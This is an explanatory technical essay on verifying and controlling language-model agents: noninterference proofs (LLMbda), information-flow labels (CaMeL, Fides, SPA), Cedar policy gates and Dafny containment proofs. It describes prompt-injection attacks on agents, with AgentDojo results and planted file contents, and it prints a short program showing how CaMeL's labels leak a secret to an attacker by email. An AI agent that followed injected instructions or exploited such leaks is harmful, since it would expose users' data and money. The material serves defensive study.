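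Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the difficulty now lies in specifications and models because proofs have become easy to produce. For example, *libshrincs* (2026) is a C program for digital signatures. A proof that it computes what its specification prescribes does not rule out forged signatures, so its developers proved security separately. Category Labs, in *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, reports a similar gap. Its first proof about balance checks on a blockchain covered a model of the checks, and only a later proof connected the model to the C++ code. The first proof was still useful because writing it exposed a design bug before the implementation existed.

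June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in an Inc. Russia report that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security. According to the same report, the testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more flaws in the verified code by testing it.

### A verified harness for language-model agents

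A theorem about an agent can cover the harness, the program that calls the model and carries out its tool calls. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proves in Lean that all its programs satisfy a form of noninterference.

Every value in LLMbda carries a label, which may include "untrusted" and "secret". A computed value carries the labels of everything that went into it. The conversation with the model has a label too, and a reply gets the label of the conversation that produced it. Tools can check labels, so a payment tool can refuse an account number that came from an untrusted web page.

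Labels are easy to track wrongly. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL, an earlier defence of this kind, which the following program illustrates:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich")
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets tmp to False and CaMeL marks it secret. The program then skips the line that would change rich, so rich stays True and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, the program sends no email. The email therefore reveals that the balance is above the threshold, although it depends only on a variable marked public.

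In LLMbda, a program can overwrite only the conversation. If a branch that depends on a secret tries to add a message to a public conversation, the run stops. This rule also stops some harmless runs, as checks that look at one run at a time usually do.

### What the theorem states

Let M be the model, a function that gives the probability of each reply to each conversation. Let e₀ and e₁ be two programs, including their data, and write e₀ ~ₘ e₁ if they differ only in parts whose labels hide them from observer m. Let ⟦e⟧ be the probabilities of the possible results of e, as that observer sees them. Leaving out the starting conversation, the theorem is

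∀M ∀m ∀e₀ ∀e₁ (e₀ ~ₘ e₁ → ∃ω (⟦e₀⟧ ≤ ω ∧ ⟦e₁⟧ ≤ ω ∧ total(ω) ≤ 1)).

The variable ω stands for a function from results to numbers. The formula quantifies over models, programs and such functions, so no solver's query language can express it directly.

The condition on ω is needed because some runs never finish. Suppose the agent answers "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.3 under one secret, and with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2 under another. In each case, the remaining 0.2 is the probability that the run doesn't finish. The smallest possible ω takes the larger probability for each answer, 0.6 and 0.3. These add up to 0.9, which is less than 1, so the condition holds. If every run finishes and the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 under one secret and 0.6 and 0.4 under the other, the larger ones add up to 1.1 and the condition fails. For agents that always finish, the condition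 therefore requires the two sets of probabilities to be equal, which is stricter than generalized noninterference.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues construct ω, much as an engineer supplies a Skolem function. They define a second way of running programs that skips a computation as soon as its label is hidden from the observer and returns a dummy value instead. Its results cannot depend on hidden data, so they are the same for e₀ and e₁. It also produces every visible result at least as often as the real program does, which gives the two inequalities.

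### What the theorem assumes about the model

The theorem assumes that the model has fixed probabilities for its replies to each conversation, and that these add up to at most 1. A second theorem, which links the mathematical definition to the program that runs, also assumes that they add up to exactly 1 and that the model draws each reply independently. A provider that let one customer's conversations influence replies to another customer would break these assumptions.

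The theorem does not assume that the model behaves well or that the harness parses replies in a particular way, so an engineer can replace the model without repeating the proof. If a web page leads the model to write malicious code, the harness runs the code under the label of the conversation that contained the page, and every value the code computes carries that label.

The guarantee has several limits:

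- A secret may influence whether a run finishes, which can reveal a little about it.
- Developers have to label data sources correctly and put checks on the tools that matter.
- The theorem treats tools and data sources as part of the program, so it does not cover a real bank's server.
- A program can "endorse" untrusted data, which removes the "untrusted" label. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing cannot expose secrets, but it can let an attacker influence actions.

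They tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, it completed 36 of 48 runs. CaMeL completed 32 with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded. In two thirds of the attack scenarios, the agent's plan never contains the tool call that the attacker needs, so the labels played little part in stopping those attacks. The other scenarios account for 423 runs, including both successful attacks. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement the harness blocks this attack, but it also blocks legitimate requests of the same kind.

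### Large trained weights

The LLMbda theorem holds for every M, including a model that replies at random, so it does not show that the agent gives correct answers or is polite. A theorem that showed either would have to use the model's particular weights.

A specification for a trained network can in principle be stated in Lean, because the network is a function made of ordinary arithmetic and its weights are a finite list of numbers. Proving that the network meets the specification is difficult, because a proof cannot check every possible prompt, and nobody knows a short reason why billions of trained weights never produce a certain kind of reply. The same obstacle limits neural network verifiers, and a proof assistant does not remove it.

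FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof of a much narrower claim, that a specific model produced a specific reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word pieces) takes about 17 seconds to check, and producing proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. Because the proof does not quantify over prompts, it gives an auditor no information about the model's next reply.

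### Choosing between a proof and a query

For an output bound on one small network, a first-order query is the better choice. The verifier runs automatically and can return an input that violates the bound if the bound is false. If an attempt to prove the bound in Lean fails, the engineer doesn't know whether the bound is false or the proof is hard to find. The engineer can also ask a language model to try proving the negation, but neither attempt is certain to finish.

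A proof assistant is worth the effort when the requirement covers all programs, all models or runs of any length, especially if one theorem applies to many systems. People also have less to trust, because they rely on the kernel and the definitions in the statement instead of a large solver and the translation that produced the query. Somebody still has to read those definitions.

Engineers can also combine a proof assistant with a neural network verifier. In Lean, they can prove by induction that any system with an inductive invariant never reaches a bad state. This theorem quantifies over all sets and all systems, so they need to prove it only once. A neural network verifier can then check the three conditions for the motor's controller and the set |x| ≤ 1.5. Lean checks everything except the verifier's answer, and it can check that too if the verifier produces a certificate that a program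 in Lean can replay.

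## Specifying language-model agents that use tools

Neural network verifiers can check the motor's controller directly but not a large language model, so language-model agents are checked at the tool call, where the program around the model turns its output into an action.

### Why the tool call

A tool call such as pay(payee = "Acme", amount = 320) consists of a tool from a fixed list and arguments of known types, and a first-order formula can refer to all of these. The sentence "Sure, I'll settle that invoice" has no such parts for a formula to refer to, and nobody has a formula for what counts as a promise to pay.

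There is also a security reason to check a model's calls in the program that carries them out, as AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains. The model can affect the outside world only through that program, so the check covers every action, including those prompted by an attacker's text. A rule in the model's instructions doesn't provide this protection, because the model can fail to follow it.

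The check constrains the arguments but doesn't establish that they are true. One of the sample policies on the same page forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and it reads that date from the tool's input, which the model fills in. If the model enters too recent a date, a late refund can go through unless the refund tool looks up the order itself. Another sample policy reads the customer's tier from the login token, which the model cannot alter. Engineers should therefore check where each variable in a policy gets its value.

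### One policy for a payment agent

Let a request r record whom the agent acts for, the payee and the amount. Suppose a company has three rules:

- Permit a payment of at most $500 to an approved payee.
- Permit an agent acting for a manager to pay at most $5,000.
- Forbid any payment to a blocked payee.

A request goes through if some permit rule applies and no forbid rule does:

Allow(r) ↔ ((approved(r) ∧ amount(r) ≤ 500) ∨ (manager(r) ∧ amount(r) ≤ 5000)) ∧ ¬blocked(r).

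The company believes that no payment above $500 can go to an unapproved payee:

∀r (Allow(r) ∧ amount(r) > 500 → approved(r)).

The solver receives the negation and looks for a request that satisfies

Allow(r) ∧ amount(r) > 500 ∧ ¬approved(r).

The solver finds a counterexample in which a manager's agent pays $501 to somebody who is neither approved nor blocked. If we add approved(r) to the manager's rule, both permit rules need an approved payee and the answer becomes "unsatisfiable". The requirement then holds for every payment in every run, whatever the model does, because every payment must pass the check. The individuals here are requests, each consisting of one number and three yes-or-no values.

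### What Cedar accepts

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for rules of this form. It has no loops and no memory, it denies whatever no rule permits, and a forbid rule overrides any permit rule. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that turns any valid policy into a formula for an SMT solver. The encoding is sound, complete and decidable, and encoding and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average in the paper's tests. Cedar rules can test whether a user belongs to a group through any chain of nested groups, which could easily have required quantifiers. The compiler avoids them by writing out a finite set of constraints on particular users and groups, for example to rule out a group that contains itself.

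The same method compares two versions of a policy. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how the solver searches for a request, together with the stored data about users and resources, that one version allows and the other refuses. If the query is unsatisfiable, the versions always agree. Exact agreement was far too strict for retrained controllers, but it is usually what someone wants when tidying up a set of rules. In Cutler and colleagues' example, an engineer rewrites the rules of a to-do application so that interns still cannot create lists. The solver finds an intern who could see the lists he owned under the old rules but cannot under the new ones.

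AWS made Cedar policies for agents generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools evaluates every request. Before new rules take effect, a solver checks for conditions that can never hold, such as a customer whose tier is both gold and platinum, and for conditions that always hold, such as "at least 100 items or fewer than 100". It also finds forbid rules that completely cancel a permit rule. These automated checks detect formulas that are vacuously true or false.

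### Rules about earlier calls

Cedar evaluates each request separately (InfoQ, 2026), so our payment agent could send ten payments of $500 to the same approved payee. Dogwood, a newer open-source language that builds on Cedar, adds conditions on what has already happened in the session. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, typical uses are requiring an approval before a transfer, limiting how often an action may run, and keeping a running total under a budget.

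A formula with a fixed number of payment variables cannot express the sum of a list of arbitrary length. The engine can instead store a running total and allow a payment only if total + amount ≤ 1000. Then "total ≤ 1000" is an inductive invariant, and checking it takes one quantifier-free query. The limit applies to each session separately, because AWS's *Temporal policies* ties the history available to a rule to a session. An agent that can open two sessions can therefore spend twice the budget.

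Rules about sequences also show the limits of a gate. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, study an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. One of their specifications is that each change to an event "must be directly followed by one send_email to every event attendee". Read literally, with one call per step, this is

∀i ∀a (Update(i) ∧ Attends(a) → Email(i + 1, a)),

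and any agent that moves a meeting with two attendees violates it, because only one email can come next. "At some later step" is presumably closer to what the researchers meant. But that version is not a safety property, so a gate can never refuse a call on those grounds. The gate could hold back all other calls until the emails have gone out, though an agent that simply stops will still have told nobody. A duty to act needs something that acts, such as ordinary code that sends the emails itself.

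### Proving the program around the model

A policy engine is effective only if the code that consults it is correct. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verified the core loop of PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. The loop moves from one step of a workflow to the next. They verified it in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier passes its proof obligations to an SMT solver.

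The Dafny code represents the model as a method without a body that returns a value of type Action. This type has four variants, and the proof must hold for every value of the type. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and take only a limited number of steps.

"Whatever the model does" would normally be a quantifier over functions, since a model maps everything that has happened so far to a next action. It disappears in two moves. Any such function produces some sequence of actions, so it is enough to cover all sequences. Induction then reduces sequences to single steps. Leaving out the starting condition, what remains has this shape:

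∀s ∀a ∀e ∀s′ (Inv(s) ∧ Step(s, a, e, s′) → Π(s, a, e, s′) ∧ Inv(s′)).

Here, a is the action the model proposes in state s, e is the event that the loop lets through, s′ is the next state, Π is the policy and Inv is an inductive invariant. A refused action counts as an event with no effect. Someone still has to supply Inv and a relation that links a simple model of the loop to a detailed one. Moon and Varshney have Claude models propose both, which takes 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny then checks each path through the workflow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

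The result holds however capable the model is, provided every outside effect passes through the loop. The proof does not cover bugs in the Python runtime or the operating system, or any route to the network that bypasses the Action type. The Action type also has to be narrow. If one of the listed tools is a general command line, the policy can allow or forbid it but does not constrain what happens inside it. This policy checks tools by name, so it also would not limit how much a listed payment tool may pay.

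### Labels as a stand-in for comparing runs

Rules about arguments cannot detect whether a message to a permitted address contains something its reader should not see, so the program has to track where the message's contents came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a research system from Microsoft. Fides uses labels like LLMbda's, but its secrecy label lists the people who may read the data. Only people who may read all the sources of a derived value may read that value. Before each call, a policy engine can require that no untrusted data influenced a consequential action and that every recipient of a message may read the data that went into it.

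Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is not supposed to see them. Once the agent has read both, whatever it writes is labelled with the permitted readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot reply to Marco without asking Alex.

The requirement behind this is noninterference, which compares two runs, so no monitor that sees one run at a time can decide it exactly. Labels approximate it from a single run by treating every possible influence as a real one, which leads to needless blocking. For example, a reply to Marco that is only about lunch is still labelled {Alex} and blocked, because nobody can tell which parts of the context the language model used.

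Fides reduces this over-counting by keeping untrusted results away from the main model. When asked to forward the top three emails, the model sees only the name of a variable that holds them, and it passes that name to the messaging tool. If it has to know something about the contents, a second model without any tools reads them and may return, say, only "yes" or "no". An attacker who controls an email then controls one bit of the main model's input. CaMeL, whose leak through the variable "rich" came up earlier, also uses two models. One turns the user's request into code before it sees any outside data, and the other reads that data. CaMeL has a policy for each tool instead of one uniform rule, and Girrens and Wang (2026) observe in *SPA* that its guarantee is therefore only as good as those policies.

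### Flows through decisions

Fides does not guarantee noninterference. Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the effect of one fixed sequence of tool calls on the stored data, and let d₁ ≈ d₂ mean that two data stores have the same public part. Explicit secrecy requires of each sequence g that the agent may take

∀d₁ ∀d₂ (d₁ ≈ d₂ → g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)).

Noninterference allows the sequence to vary with the data. If the agent does g₁ on d₁ and g₂ on d₂, noninterference requires g₁(d₁) ≈ g₂(d₂).

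Suppose an agent reads a confidential diagnosis and calls page_doctor() only if the diagnosis is serious. Outsiders can see the call, but the tool takes no arguments that could carry a label. For each fixed sequence of actions, with or without the call, the visible effect is the same whatever the diagnosis, so explicit secrecy holds. Yet anyone who sees the call learns that the diagnosis is serious. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially forbid any publicly visible call after the agent has read a secret.

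Girrens and Wang close this gap by labelling decisions as well as data. In SPA, a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, in a small language with conditions and loops. A checker gives every step inside a branch the label of the condition that leads to it. The call to page_doctor() inherits the label of the diagnosis, but the tool's policy allows only public influences, so the checker rejects the whole plan before it starts. The "rich" leak cannot be written in this language, because a plan may not assign a variable twice and a variable set inside a branch is not visible outside it.

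Labelling decisions is the standard way to make label tracking sound for noninterference, apart from leaks through timing or through whether a run finishes.

### What the checks cost

Both groups used AgentDojo, whose tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. With GPT-4o as the model, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on a plain agent, 21 on Fides with its policy checks switched off, and none on either agent with the checks on. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without attacks.

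| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Plain, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks alone stopped every attack, so the variables and the second model improve usefulness rather than security. They recover about eight points on average, and about 16 when o1, a stronger model, does the planning. Many of the failures are intended, such as those on banking tasks that ask the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

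SPA's stricter checks reduced task completion more. With the small model gpt-5.4-nano, it completed 53.0% of tasks without them and 29.0% with them, while the share of successful attacks fell from 0.4% (four of 949) to 0.0%. Fixing the plan in advance apparently left few attacks for the labels to stop, at least on this benchmark, where most attacks plant instructions for the model to follow. The labels might help more against an attacker who leaves the plan alone and only changes an account number in an invoice.

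Agents can stay much more useful under weaker guarantees. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares each call, just before it runs, with the permissions that the user's request implies. Its agent lost at most three points of usefulness across eight benchmarks, and it had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. However, the tested version may restore a call that one of its two checks has blocked, and the full guarantee covers only a stricter version.

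### From English rules to formulas

All these checks need a formula, but most companies have to translate one from a document in English, and it is easy to make small mistakes in the translation. For example, a sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar policy meant to enforce it has the condition amount < 500, which excludes a refund of exactly $500.

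This error is harmless, but it would survive the automatic checks for impossible and always-true conditions, because the policy is neither. It comes to light if someone writes the rule down a second time, independently, and gives the solver the difference:

amount ≤ 500 ∧ ¬(amount < 500).

The solver returns 500.

AWS lets administrators write rules in English, which a language model translates into Cedar before the solver checks for the defects described above. Another Amazon product, Automated Reasoning checks, translates English into rules in SMT-LIB, according to *VERAFI* (2025). *VERAFI* puts such rules into the agent's prompt as guidance, which may improve the agent's answers but doesn't guarantee that they follow the rules.

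In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, even the best model's specifications failed on more than a fifth of the programming problems. Access rules are shorter than program specifications, so the failure rate for policies may be lower. But a company's refund rules, unlike programming problems, seldom come with examples of correct and incorrect outputs to test against.

When no such examples are available, independent translations can be used instead. VERIMED, the system in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), has a model formalise each requirement for a medical device several times and compares the results with a solver. When the results disagree, the requirement is often one that people could also read in two ways. Agreement is weaker evidence, because samples from one model can share a misreading. *FOL-Proof* (2026) reduces this risk by using fixed grammatical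 rules, rather than a language model, to derive the possible readings of a sentence. An SMT solver then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them.

Moon and Varshney use language models to write both the specification and the proof for PocketFlow, so a specification that accepts everything would pass unnoticed. To guard against this, they withhold the code from the model that writes the safety property, so it cannot simply describe what the code already does. The pipeline then damages the proof on purpose, once by reducing the invariant to almost nothing and once by inserting a plausible mistake, and Dafny must reject both versions.

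Every specification in their four runs passed these tests, but one kind still ruled nothing out. For an agent that searches documents, the template for safety properties had no field for the documents it retrieves. Given the code, the model identified the mismatch and left the template's field blank, so the safety property quantified over an empty list and was true of every run of the agent. The damaged proofs did not reveal this because the damage was to a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney conclude that a further check is needed to confirm that some reachable state puts something in each list the property quantifies over. A deliberately broken agent, such as one that retrieves a forbidden document, would also have exposed the problem, because the verifier would have accepted that agent.

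Doshi and colleagues address the step before translation, deciding what to require. They use a method from aviation safety to list the people affected, what each could lose, and which behaviour of the system could cause the loss. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the calendar agent moves the meeting and tells the colleague why, with no attacker involved. They wrote the resulting rules in Alloy, a modelling language based on first-order logic, whose analyser checks all runs up to a chosen length. It quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, but this result does not cover longer runs.

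### "Causes no harm"

None of these systems attempts a requirement such as "the agent causes no harm". Moon and Varshney exclude even truthfulness, because it depends on what the agent's words mean. As a formula, the requirement looks simple:

∀a ∀w (World(a, w) → ¬Harm(w)).

Here a ranges over the actions the agent may take and w over the outcomes that may follow. The quantifiers do not alternate, and a solver could refute the formula with a single pair (a, w). The formula still lacks definitions of World and Harm.

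*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes verifying AI systems with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. The certificate may bound the probability of harm instead of excluding harm. The verifier has to cover all the system's outputs and all the outcomes the model allows. If the modellers are unsure which model is right, it also has to cover a family of models. The quantifier "for every model" then ranges over functions or relations, unless a template reduces the family to a few numerical parameters.

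Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) disputes the premise World, not the quantifiers. A proof is about symbols, and whether they match the world has to be measured. For the most feared dangers, such as engineered diseases, the biology and human behaviour are too complex to model as precisely as a proof requires, and nobody could measure the starting conditions. A machine's certificate also does not show that the machine was built as described, so somebody has to keep inspecting it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic likewise argued against relying on verification as the main route to safe AI.

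Nora Ammann and others reply that the proposal never offered certainty about the world. Its guarantees are relative to a model with explicit uncertainty, which can err on the side of caution and cover a limited domain. In the terms used here, limiting the domain narrows the range of w, and erring on the side of caution makes World deliberately too permissive. This reduction is sound as long as World includes everything that can happen.

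Dickson's objection applies to that last condition. The condition is easy to meet for a payment agent, because World is little more than the company's ledger and the list of approved payees. But nobody can currently list the outcomes for an agent that designs proteins, and a model conservative enough to include them all would probably rule out every design.

ARIA, the British research agency, took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, which originally planned to build "gatekeepers" for particular domains such as energy networks. A gatekeeper checks a proposed action against a model of the domain before the action takes effect. This removes the quantifier over a, since the verifier handles one action at a time, as Cedar does with requests. The quantifier over outcomes remains, and the check over those outcomes is only as trustworthy as the model of the network.
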